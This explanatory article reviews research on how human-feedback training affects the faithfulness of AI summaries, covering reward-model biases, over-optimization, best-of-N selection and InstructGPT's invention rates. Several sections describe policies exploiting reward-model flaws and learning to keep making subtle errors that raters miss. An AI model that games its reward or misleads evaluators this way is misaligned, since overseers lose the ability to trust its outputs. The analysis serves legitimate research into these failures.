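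Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but they used the newer Llama 3.1, asked for the reasoning before the answer, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but removed the passage from the reward model and shortened it again for the model in training, accuracy stayed close to random guessing. So access to the passage made a large difference. They didn't repeat the study with human raters, so we don't know whether the improved model's remaining errors would have been unusually convincing.

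Wen's team replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters often can't check a long source. That is a fair description of some rating work, but in OpenAI's summarization experiments the reward model received the source text along with the summary. The rise in wrong approvals is therefore weak evidence of what feedback does to summaries of Reddit posts. The figures from before the reinforcement learning are more useful because they don't depend on the flawed training. Given three minutes for a 16-minute passage, experienced and motivated raters already approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers, compared with the 50% that random guessing would have approved.

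### Claims checked by people who had read the book

Ratings of whole summaries don't show how many statements are wrong. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, measured this for books and avoided most of the cost by hiring people who had already read them for pleasure. Fourteen readers covered 26 novels and other narrative books from 2023 and 2024, recent enough that the models were unlikely to know them from training. Five language models summarized each book by summarizing its parts and merging the results, a method like Wu's. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers labeled each one for faithfulness and gave evidence from the text.

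| Model | Tokens of the book read at once | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Claims per summary not rated faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 8.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 5.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 2.1 |

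(Readers couldn't verify the remaining claims. The last column multiplies the average number of claims by the share not rated faithful.)

Even Claude 3 Opus, the most faithful model, made about two claims per summary that a reader didn't fully accept. Only five summaries in the study had every claim rated faithful. Reading the source in small pieces doesn't seem to be the only cause of unfaithful claims. GPT-4 read 2,048 tokens at a time and GPT-4 Turbo read 100,000, yet their faithfulness was almost equal. They are different models, though, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the source.

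Someone who hasn't read the book would struggle to catch these errors. In one summary of a novel about a stolen manuscript, the dead author's mother confronts the thief. The reader who checked the summary noted that she never does, which nobody could know from a single chapter. In another summary, a character's father presses him to join the family business, but in the book the father bribes people to get the son his dream job. About half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analyzed required this kind of indirect reasoning to refute, and 37% directly contradicted the text.

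One reader who had already read the book could tell right away whether a claim about its themes was true but had trouble finding a quotation to prove it. Labeling and documenting five summaries of one book took about 11 hours on average, on top of the time spent reading it, and cost $200. At that rate, 10,000 book-length comparisons would take too much time and money for most projects, even if they could find enough readers.

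Models were not yet a good substitute for these readers. On claims from seven of the books, the best automatic checker was Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its prompt. It scored 0.58 at identifying unfaithful claims, where 1 means flagging all of them and nothing else. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the entire book and 0.26 with only the evidence that readers had quoted, so a few quotations were evidently not enough to judge many of the claims. Kim and colleagues suggest that better checkers could also provide a reward in training.

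The summaries date from February 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, so these error rates don't describe current systems. The study also doesn't show whether human feedback raised or lowered the rates, because it didn't include the same models before that training.

More recent work reduces how much a person has to read. For *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unsupported and contradictory statements in summaries of novels, annotators worked with sections of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens from 29 Chinese books. One person summarized each section and two others corrected the summary. The English part uses existing human-written summaries of single chapters. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) uses a language model instead of a person to compare each summary sentence with an excerpt of the novel and label the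 type of error. A chapter would be enough to correct the mistaken marriage proposal, but not to rule out a confrontation that could have happened anywhere in the book.

Summaries of famous books can be easier to check because many people have read the books, but models have often learned about those books in training. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with summaries they wrote from memory. The models also judged the summaries and generally preferred those based on the full text. For some works, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, they preferred the summaries from memory in many of the comparisons. A good summary of a classic is therefore weak evidence that a model can summarize an unfamiliar book faithfully. The study also recorded the models' preferences without checking each claim, and no human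 experts confirmed them.

### Why length changes the explanation

The length of the source affects inability to check more than it affects the other two reasons an error can survive. The reading times below assume 240 words a minute, except for the book, where raters recorded their time.

| Source | Length | Time to read it | What raters had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit post, 2020 experiment | At most 512 tokens | Under 2 minutes | The whole post, and probably about 3 minutes per comparison |
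| Passage, Saunders and colleagues | 2,048 to 3,840 tokens | 6 to 12 minutes | The whole passage and no time limit |
| Passage, Wen and colleagues | About 5,000 tokens | About 16 minutes | The whole passage for 3 minutes |
| Book, Wu and colleagues | Over 100,000 words | Over 12 hours | One short passage, or summaries by the model |

During training on books, no rater compared a summary with the whole book, so even a perfectly careful rater who cared only about accuracy would have approved some false statements. Raters who had read the whole book gave the final summaries low scores and could describe mistakes in detail. The training raters' inability to check summaries against the book is therefore a good explanation for why training didn't remove many of these errors, although the model's own narrow view of the book helps explain why it made them.

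Source length is a much weaker explanation for errors in a 40-word summary of a Reddit post. The rater who gave full marks to the summary that merged two of the poster's questions had the whole post available, and it was short enough to read twice. More time or a shorter passage would probably have made little difference. A critique pointing out the merged question might have helped, if the rater cared enough about the mistake to lower the score.

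## What the reward model learned about facts and what optimization did with it

When a rater rejects a summary because of an error, training discourages similar errors only if the reward model learns to score them lower. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by altering summaries in known ways and checking which version their reward models scored higher. Summaries that reversed people's roles nearly always scored lower. The models did less well when the better summary was also shorter, and none of the tests inserted a plausible invented fact.

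### Scores for altered summaries

The table shows how often each reward model gave the better summary the higher score. Guessing would get 50%.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| The post's title | The title of another post from the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences in shuffled order | 68.1% | 75.5% |
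| The post's title | The title printed twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary | The reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

These figures come from the appendix table of constructed comparisons. The main text gives slightly different figures for reversed roles, 92.9% and 97.2%, and doesn't explain the difference.

The reward models clearly used the source, because they detected titles taken from other posts, which read well alone and can only be recognized as wrong by checking the post. But 42% of the time, the larger model gave a title a higher score when it was printed twice instead of once, although the repetition adds no information.

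Stiennon and colleagues also asked raters to improve existing summaries with small edits. Other raters then compared the two versions without knowing which one had been edited. The next table shows how often they preferred the edited version, using figures from a separate appendix table.

| Effect of the edit on length | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
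| Longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| All edits | 81.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

(The main text has 79.4%, 82.8% and 84.1% for all edits, and 62.6% against 76.4% for the larger model and raters on shorter ones.)

The larger reward model did almost as well as people overall, but the averages imply that only about a quarter of the edits shortened a summary. If half had, the model would have scored about 78% overall, against 82% for people.

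When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model still scored the unedited version higher about a third of the time. This matters for faithfulness because the simplest way to fix an invented detail is to delete it. Not all of these edits concerned facts, and the paper doesn't say how many did.

The size of a penalty also matters, because a summary can make up for a small penalty with extra coverage. The paper doesn't report how far the reward fell when roles were reversed. It does print seven very short edits, drawn at random from those that changed the reward by more than 0.5. One replaced "I don't like her" with "I still like her", and the reward rose by 0.64. The formula that links rewards to choices predicts that raters would prefer the corrected version about 65% of the time, which is a modest margin for a correction that reverses what the summary says the poster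 feels. Another edit changed "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone" in a summary about a friend smashing the poster's phone. The reward fell by 0.64, although a person had made the edit to improve the summary.

### How much of the length bias came from raters

Raters favored longer summaries too, so the reward model's bias is partly an accurate copy of theirs. The appendix reports how often each picked the longer of two summaries written by the same model:

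| Summaries by | Raters | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised baseline, Reddit | 54.4% | 54.3% |
| 6.7B supervised baseline, Reddit | 56.9% | 60.3% |
| 6.7B feedback-trained model, Reddit | 55.8% | 59.8% |
| 6.7B supervised model, news | 62.4% | 64.7% |

The reward model favored longer summaries more than raters did in three of the four cases, by two to four points. The standard errors are roughly one to two points, so only the gap for the 6.7B supervised baseline is clearly larger than chance would explain. Most of the preference for length came from the raters. The reward model seems to have extended it to cases where raters would have made an exception, such as when cutting words improved a summary.

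### Why a reversed role is an easier test than an invented detail

In the wedding-dress post, the poster worries about offending her future mother-in-law, so a summary with the roles reversed would say the mother-in-law worries about offending the poster. One sentence in the post contradicts that, so a reward model can catch the error by comparing the summary with that sentence. Some reversals will also sound odd even to someone who hasn't read the post, and a reward model could mark those down without using the source.

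Now suppose a summary adds that the wedding is in June, when the post gives no date. This doesn't contradict the post, so to penalize it, the reward model has to detect that the date is missing from the post. It can learn to do that only if raters often rejected such additions. The invented detail also makes the summary longer and seemingly more informative, and the reward model tends to score both qualities higher, which can offset the penalty for the error. A reversed summary gets no such benefit because it is about as long as the original and covers the same events.

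The "What should I do?" test comes closest to this case. Stiennon and colleagues added that question to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The summary then attributes to the poster a question they probably didn't ask. The smaller reward model scored the summary with the added question higher 66% of the time. The larger one did so 26% of the time, about ten times its failure rate on reversed roles.

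A likely reason is that about two thirds of the posts in the dataset concern relationships, and many of those end by asking for advice. A closing question in the summary is therefore usually supported by the post, and the smaller reward model may have learned to reward one even when the post didn't ask it. It could also reward other invented details that suit the type of post. The larger model did better, which suggests that scale helps, but the test used only one stock sentence.

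### A worked example of missed and discounted errors

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a plain summary is faithful, and a fuller one adds a key point that raises the reward from raters by 0.30. The extra point comes with an unsupported claim, which lowers the reward by 0.40 if the rater notices it, and raters notice it half the time.

The fuller summary is 0.10 behind and wins 47.5% of comparisons when the rater notices, but is 0.30 ahead and wins 57.4% when the rater doesn't. On average it wins about 52.5%, so the reward model learns to score it about 0.10 higher. The next table varies the assumptions.

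| How often raters notice the claim | Cost when they notice | Fuller summary wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 52.5% |
| 25% | 0.80 | 52.5% |
| 100% | 0.20 | 52.5% |
| 90% | 0.40 | 48.5% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 47.6% |

Raters who miss three quarters of the errors but penalize the rest heavily produce the same win rate as raters who notice every error but penalize each one lightly. The overall choices depend almost entirely on the notice rate multiplied by the penalty for each noticed error, so it is impossible to tell from them which of the two is low. Starting from the first row, raising either one is enough to make the faithful summary win.

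A reward model is trained to predict raters' choices, so a more accurate one wouldn't solve the problem. It would match the raters more closely, including in what they overlook. On pairs of summaries from the 6.7B supervised baseline, the 6.7B reward model already agreed with raters 69.7% of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with each other (70.8%). Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data added about 1.1 points of accuracy and doubling the reward model's size added about 1.8.

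The reward model could also learn that raters catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose raters notice one kind 90% of the time and another 20%, with the other numbers unchanged. The fuller summary then wins 48.5% of comparisons when its errors are of the first kind and 55.5% when they are of the second. A policy trained on these rewards would learn to avoid the easily noticed errors and keep making the subtle ones.

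### How optimization magnifies a slight preference

A win rate of 52.5% sounds almost harmless. But reinforcement learning doesn't simply reproduce raters' preferences in the same proportions. The policy that maximizes the full reward, including the KL penalty, is

π(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Stiennon and colleagues set β, the strength of the penalty, to 0.05 for both of their main models, which multiplies every difference in reward by 20 before the exponential. In the worked example, the gap of 0.10 becomes 2, and exp(2) is about 7. The ratio of the fuller summary's probability, with its unsupported claim, to the plain summary's is therefore about seven times what it was under the supervised baseline. If raters had noticed the claim 90% of the time, the gap would be −0.06 and the ratio would fall to 0.3 times its baseline value.

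PPO only approximates this ideal policy, so the real shifts may be smaller. But the models always chose the most probable next word in the final tests, which can turn a moderate shift in probability into something the model does every time.

The final policies moved considerably from the supervised baseline, with a KL divergence of 14 for the larger model and 18 for the smaller one. The larger model's summaries averaged 37 tokens, so a divergence of 14 means it gave each token, on average, about 1.5 times the probability the baseline did.

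### Over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier 1.3B reward model, varying the KL penalty to see how far optimization could go before it stopped helping. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further. The divergence reached 3.8 with β at 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07, and 19 at 0.05. The most extreme policy whose samples they print reached 250.

Raters compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, and the researchers plotted the actual win rate against the one the reward model predicted. Light optimization produced summaries that raters liked more. With further optimization, the predicted win rate kept rising while the actual one fell behind and then dropped, and eventually the two were negatively correlated.

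The reward model had learned from comparisons of a limited set of summaries, and the policy had moved to a kind of text that those comparisons didn't cover. One remedy is to collect new comparisons of that kind of text. The data for the final reward models included about 8,300 comparisons in which both summaries came from the same policy, either the one with a divergence of 9.4 or the one with 19. New comparisons correct faults that raters can see, but they do much less to correct an error that raters also miss in the new summaries.

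The researchers studied a simpler form of optimization too, called best-of-N. The supervised baseline writes N summaries, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. No further training is necessary, and the divergence from the baseline has an exact formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

We can derive the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from ordinary sampling by ranking every possible summary by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single random summary is equally likely to fall anywhere. If there are no ties, the best of N has density N·u^(N−1) at rank u. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, or log N + (N − 1) times the average of log u. Since log u averages −1/N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. This gives 1.2 for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 6.6 for N = 2,048, the largest value the researchers tried.

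Best-of-N sampling shows how optimization can select for a reward model's mistakes. Suppose 1 in 100 baseline summaries contains an invented detail, and the reward model scores those summaries above all others. Even though the baseline and the reward model stay the same, the chance that the chosen summary contains an invention rises from 1% with a single sample to 8% with the best of 8, 47% with the best of 64, and nearly 100% with the best of 512.

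At the same average reward, raters found best-of-N and PPO summaries about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the baseline. The same KL divergence can therefore reflect different amounts of over-optimization in the two methods. When ROUGE replaced the reward model, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level.

The appendix includes eight summaries from the policy with a divergence of 250. All eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and a plea, usually "pls halp". For a post about a broken fridge, the policy wrote that the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Stiennon and colleagues say these summaries are low quality but still give the rough gist.

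The policy's summaries also appear to contain a lot of unsupported content. Six of the eight mention an attempted compromise, but none of the matching reference summaries do. One reference describes a girlfriend who is secretive about her own social media, and the policy's version has her "obsessively snooping through personal stuff". The paper doesn't print the original posts, so some of these details could be in them. The constant pleas resemble the added "What should I do?" that the smaller reward model mildly preferred, and heavy optimization may have turned that bias into a fixed habit.

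The over-optimization curves measure how often raters preferred a policy's summaries to the references, but nobody scored the same summaries for accuracy at each level of optimization. If raters missed many errors, faithfulness could have started to fall while preference was still rising. It could also have held up longer than preference, if raters first turned against the strange style. The final policies scored higher for accuracy than their baselines, so moderate optimization didn't produce anything like the garbled samples, but a comparison with the baselines alone doesn't show at what level of optimization accuracy peaks.

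### Tests of reward models since 2025

Newer reward models do fairly well at spotting false statements in answers to general questions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 475 prompts from real users, each paired with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. The reward model has to score the accurate answer highest, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Some of the inaccurate answers came from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. Two language models judged every answer, and the researchers kept a label only if both agreed.

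The best score was 87.2%, and several others were above 80%. These scores understate accuracy on single pairs because one mistake among three comparisons counts as a failure. A model with only 8 billion parameters scored 84.6%, so it got between 85% and 95% of the individual pairs right.

The labels contain some mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 suspicious items from this part of the benchmark and found that about half were mislabeled. The audit selected the most doubtful items, so the overall error rate is probably much lower. In some of the other flagged items, the label was correct but the models had chosen a wrong answer that read more smoothly.

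A model can do well on this test by knowing facts about the world. Judging a summary requires comparing it with a particular source, and models do much worse at that. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries based on a supplied text. Its rules put faithfulness before completeness and completeness before concision, so a faithful summary should beat a fuller one that contains an unsupported claim. OpenAI's 2020 instructions left that choice to the rater. The best model tested, OpenAI's o1, judged 55.3% of all the pairs correctly, which required choosing the better response in both orders.

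Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, ran three specialist reward models on a held-out part of that benchmark. These are their results on summaries, with guessing at 50%:

| Reward model | Chose the more faithful | Chose the more complete | Chose the more concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 60.0% | 46.0% | 38.8% |
| Selene-1-Mini-8B | 56.8% | 38.3% | 64.1% |
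| SFR-Judge-8B | 52.3% | 31.9% | 85.0% |

Judging from the percentages, each column covers only about 40 to 50 pairs. The 95% interval for the best faithfulness score runs from 46% to 72%, so none of the three models was clearly better than guessing. Like the 2020 reward models, Skywork usually scored the wordier summary higher, while SFR-Judge strongly favored the concise one.

General preference data may be part of the problem. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues report that reward models trained on it struggle to judge whether an answer is faithful to retrieved documents, and propose training on pairs that put support from the documents ahead of style. But changing the data hasn't reliably fixed the problem for summaries. Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral-8B, a general language model, on 2,540 pairs labeled to prioritize faithfulness over completeness. Its overall test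 accuracy rose from 56.8% to 72.7%. The largest gain, from 30% to 78%, was in preferring a refusal when the supplied text contained no answer. Its accuracy on summary faithfulness was 56.8% both before and after training.

They also read 40 of the trained model's remaining mistakes. In 28% of them, both responses were long, and the unfaithful one was often fluent and closely followed the source's structure. The model gave the two almost equal scores. Raters often miss this kind of error too.

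A model trained specifically to judge whether a source supports a summary can do better than general language models. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compared the two approaches on 7,793 summaries from SEAHORSE, a multilingual collection in which people judged whether the source supports each summary. A metric trained on SEAHORSE had a correlation of 0.59 with those judgments. General language models given the raters' instructions, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 0.42 to 0.50.

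The dedicated metric had an advantage because it learned from the same dataset and could pick up its raters' habits along with their standards. The general models matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time, and human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries. They may make the same mistakes, or may have caught errors that the raters missed. Gehrmann acknowledges that problems in the human labels could explain some of the gap, and concludes that it is unclear whether general models have caught up with dedicated ones.

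Rewards designed for factual accuracy can also measure something else. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran several published training methods for long answers to factual questions and examined what their rewards favored. One reward, FactGRPO, counts supported claims and gives irrelevant true claims nearly as much credit as relevant ones, so a model can raise its score by adding irrelevant facts. Another, FAITH, gives credit for brevity. The FLAME method's reward scored the original model's answers above those of the FLAME-trained model.

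## Faithfulness before and after human feedback training

Human feedback training can appear to help or hurt faithfulness depending on the baseline. When working from a supplied text, OpenAI's InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3, but more than twice as often as models trained only on human-written examples. Later tests on Reddit posts found lower consistency scores after feedback training, although these tests relied on automatic metrics. In contrast, human raters scored OpenAI's 2020 feedback-trained summarizers as more accurate than their supervised baselines.

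### InstructGPT and its two baselines

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow written instructions, with summarization as one task among many. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training, which used the same steps as the TL;DR project. About 40 contractors wrote example responses for the supervised models to imitate, ranked four to nine responses per prompt to train the reward model, and did the main evaluations.

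In those evaluations, raters answered yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it contained a "hallucination". On closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a text or answering questions about a passage, a hallucination meant information that the input doesn't contain. That is close to the definition of unsupported content, but the published rates combine summaries with the other tasks.

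Ouyang and colleagues report that the rate fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. Their paper shows the supervised models' rate only in a chart, but OpenAI's post announcing InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), includes the numbers.

| | GPT-3 | Supervised only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
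| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The post's 17.2% doesn't match the paper's 21%, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. By either figure, InstructGPT invented content more than twice as often as the supervised models. If each rate came from only 200 responses, the 95% interval for the gap between 7.8% and 17.2% would be about 3 to 16 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap.

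InstructGPT was worse than the supervised models at keeping to a supplied text, but it scored twice as high as they did on TruthfulQA. This benchmark measures how truthfully models answer questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, and it supplies no source text. The supervised models had scored no better than GPT-3.

Raters preferred InstructGPT to the largest supervised model about 73% of the time. This shows that a model can win most comparisons while doing worse on closed-domain tasks, where invention is a fault. It isn't evidence that raters chose summaries with invented details, because the comparisons covered every kind of prompt and only about 12% of the test prompts were closed-domain.

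### Why InstructGPT invented more than the supervised models

Reinforcement learning didn't start from the supervised models in the table. OpenAI trained those models for 16 passes through the example responses and kept the versions that the reward model scored highest. For InstructGPT, it started again from GPT-3, made only two passes through the examples and mixed in 10% pretraining data. It kept mixing in pretraining data during reinforcement learning. InstructGPT may therefore have kept more of GPT-3's tendency to make things up than the supervised models did, regardless of what it learned from human comparisons. The best baseline would be the model after those two passes, but the published rates don't include it.

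Response length may also explain some of the rise. About nine tenths of the example responses answered prompts contractors wrote, and half of those responses were 18 tokens or shorter. A model that imitates short responses has fewer chances to make something up. If every detail were equally likely to be made up, InstructGPT's responses would need about 2.3 times as many details as the supervised models' to explain the rise from 7.8% to 17.2%. That is possible, but the paper doesn't compare response lengths on these tasks.

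The contractors' instructions could also have had an effect. When ranking responses for training, the contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness. For the final evaluation, OpenAI told them that truthfulness usually mattered more. The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those used in the evaluation. There was a similar mismatch in 2020, when only the scoring rubric capped the accuracy score of a summary with an unsupported detail. Even under the final instructions, raters could prefer a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, unless the stakes were high.

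Most prompts also called for new content. About 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and 4% were for summarization. An added detail can improve a story but makes a summary unfaithful, so a reward model trained on both has to learn to favor such details only where they are appropriate. If it learned this imperfectly, reinforcement learning would have encouraged some additions in summaries too.

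These explanations could all be true, and OpenAI didn't run an experiment to separate them. The figures show that the finished InstructGPT models were less faithful than the supervised models, but they don't show how much of the difference came from human feedback.

### How much GPT-3 improved with a few examples

GPT-3 is a weak baseline because it often failed to do the task. When OpenAI prompted it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote similar requests, such as one to explain the theory of gravity. In Zhang and colleagues' study of news summaries, GPT-3 wrongly described a £140,000 handbag as the most expensive in the world, then ended its summary with the question "What is the main idea of the article?"

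In the same study, the researchers also prompted GPT-3 for summaries in two ways, once with only an instruction and once with five articles and their reference summaries. The table shows the percentage of summaries that crowd workers judged faithful. The "Instruct" models are OpenAI's instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, and the researchers inferred the models' sizes from their names.

| Model | CNN/Daily Mail, no examples | CNN/Daily Mail, five examples | XSum, no examples | XSum, five examples |
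|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350M | 29% | 86% | 26% | not reported |
| Instruct Ada, 350M | 88% | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 29% | 97% | 77% | 75% |
| Instruct Curie, 6.7B | 97% | 96% | 96% | 85% |
| GPT-3, 175B | 76% | 99% | 80% | 69% |
| Instruct Davinci, 175B | 99% | 98% | 97% | 77% |

Instruction tuning made a large difference to faithfulness at every model size when the prompt contained no examples, but the difference disappeared when it contained five examples from CNN/Daily Mail. The faithfulness of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 rose from 29% to 97% without further training, so it could already write faithful news summaries once the prompt showed what a summary should look like.

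On XSum, the examples lowered most of the scores because the reference summaries are often unfaithful. Given the same five examples, Instruct Davinci still scored 8 points higher than the largest GPT-3, but with 100 articles, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −4 to 20 points.

A comparison with an unprompted GPT-3 therefore measures the combined effect of instruction tuning on understanding the request and keeping to the source. A good deal of InstructGPT's improvement from 41% to 21% probably comes from understanding the request better.

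Instruct Davinci also probably doesn't show the effect of reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues suggested learning from human feedback as one reason for its success, alongside better summarization data and training on many other tasks, but they didn't know how OpenAI had trained it. They appear to have tested davinci-002, which, according to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, was trained to imitate human-written examples and highly scored outputs from other models. Some of this training data was selected using people's ratings, but davinci-003 was the first model in the series trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

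Instruct Davinci also copied a lot, taking about 92% of the words in its summaries from the article, in stretches averaging 12 words. Freelance writers hired to summarize the same articles took 81% of their words from the article, in stretches of about two words. Mechanical Turk workers judged 98% of the model's summaries faithful and 93% of the writers'. The model's extra copying could account for that small difference. Mechanical Turk workers also accepted nearly every summary in the STORYSUMM test, so scores this close to 100% may be too high.

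Feedback and imitation can teach a model different things, as shown by one of the writers who later served as a judge. This person's own summaries took 86% of their words from the article, in short stretches, but as a judge they preferred the model's much more extractive summaries 57% of the time. A model that imitated this person's writing would paraphrase more than one that learned from their choices. The example is only suggestive because it involves a single judge.

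### How the quality of the examples changes the comparison

Supervised baselines can be weak too. Zhang and colleagues tested Pegasus and BRIO, two summarizers fine-tuned on each dataset's own reference summaries. On CNN/Daily Mail, crowd workers judged 97% and 94% of their summaries faithful, close to Instruct Davinci's 99%. On XSum, the figures were 57% and 58%, compared with 97% for Instruct Davinci without examples.

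Fine-tuning on XSum's reference summaries, which add facts missing from the articles, had taught these models to do the same. A feedback-trained model could beat them simply because it hadn't learned from those references. The researchers point out that fine-tuned models might do much better with higher-quality training summaries, so their results don't show that fine-tuning is a worse method.

InstructGPT's supervised models were trained to imitate better data. Contractors wrote the example responses specifically for training, with instructions and feedback from OpenAI. Imitating these responses produced models that rarely invented content, so feedback training had more room to reduce their faithfulness than to improve it.

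### Lower consistency scores on TL;DR

Ye and colleagues ran an experiment closer to OpenAI's original, using TL;DR posts and human comparisons of summaries. They were testing an alternative to human feedback, so their results also include models trained on people's overall preferences.

They used four models: BART, an older summarizer with 406 million parameters; GPT-J, with 6 billion; LLaMA-3.2, with 3 billion; and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They measured consistency with AlignScore and with FactCC, an older metric of whether the source as a whole implies the summary. Higher scores are better on both.

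| Model | Metric | Before | After human feedback | After training on two metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | AlignScore | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| | FactCC | 43.2 | 41.5 | 65.6 |
| GPT-J | AlignScore | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| | FactCC | 30.9 | 34.1 | 46.0 |
| LLaMA | AlignScore | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| | FactCC | 73.7 | 64.1 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek | AlignScore | 89.1 | not tested | 90.9 |
| | FactCC | 66.7 | not tested | 75.8 |

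AlignScore fell after human feedback for all three models that received it, by 11.8 points for BART, 8.1 for GPT-J and 1.2 for LLaMA. FactCC fell for BART and LLaMA but rose by 3.2 points for GPT-J. Before any preference training, GPT-J scored higher than BART on AlignScore but well below it on FactCC.

The paper labels LLaMA's "before" row as supervised fine-tuning, but the researchers used the released model, which Meta had already trained with human feedback. The drop of 1.2 points therefore measures the effect of a second round of feedback, on TL;DR summaries. Only BART and GPT-J are compared with a supervised baseline.

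Those two comparisons also have problems. The feedback-trained GPT-J was a public model that another group had trained to reproduce OpenAI's work, and Ye and colleagues trained the feedback versions of BART and LLaMA themselves with open-source software. These models may have been tuned less carefully than OpenAI's. BART got worse on every metric in the paper, including overlap with the reference summaries and a score meant to reflect coherence, so its training may have gone badly.

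The result also conflicts with Roit and colleagues' check of OpenAI's own summaries, where the larger feedback-trained model scored about as well as a supervised T5. Neither study compared the same model before and after OpenAI's training. Roit and colleagues compared OpenAI's feedback-trained model with an unrelated baseline, while the other study compared reproductions of the training with matched baselines.

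Longer summaries could explain part of the drop, since feedback-trained summarizers tend to write more. OpenAI's summaries were about a third longer than the T5 baseline's. If feedback lengthened BART's and GPT-J's summaries by the same proportion, length would account for about 4 of the 12 points BART lost and 3 of the 8 GPT-J lost. This assumes that each detail has the same risk of being unsupported and that AlignScore is the probability that a whole summary is supported. The estimate is rough because AlignScore isn't really a probability and the paper doesn't report the lengths of the models' summaries or how much they copied.

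Ye and colleagues used the same search method for all their final tests, so differences in how the models chose their words shouldn't affect the results in the table.

### An alternative that trains on agreement between metrics

Ye and colleagues suspected that overall human preferences give too little weight to factual errors, and they cite the study by Hosking and colleagues as evidence. Their method replaces human comparisons with automatic ones and needs only source texts, not reference summaries.

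For each source, the model writes two summaries. One is the most probable summary found by beam search, which keeps several promising partial summaries at each word and extends them all. The other is either the second most probable summary from the same search or a summary made by always taking the most probable next word. The two are usually very similar, so a difference in their consistency scores is less likely to come from style or length.

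Two metrics that take fairly little compute then score both summaries. SBERTScore compares the meaning of each summary sentence with that of the most similar source sentence, and SummaC uses an entailment model. The pair goes into the training set only if both metrics score the same summary higher. The metrics ranked the summaries differently in 27% to 37% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset.

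The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, in which a summary's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β). Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ] + a term that depends only on x

The last term is the same for both summaries of a source, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the usual loss for a reward model gives

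loss = −log sigmoid( β log[ π(preferred) / π_start(preferred) ] − β log[ π(rejected) / π_start(rejected) ] )

The paper gives a shorter version without the starting model. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the model then becomes twice as likely to write the preferred summary and half as likely to write the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 with an illustrative β of 0.1. The summarizer learns directly from the pairs and in effect serves as its own reward model.

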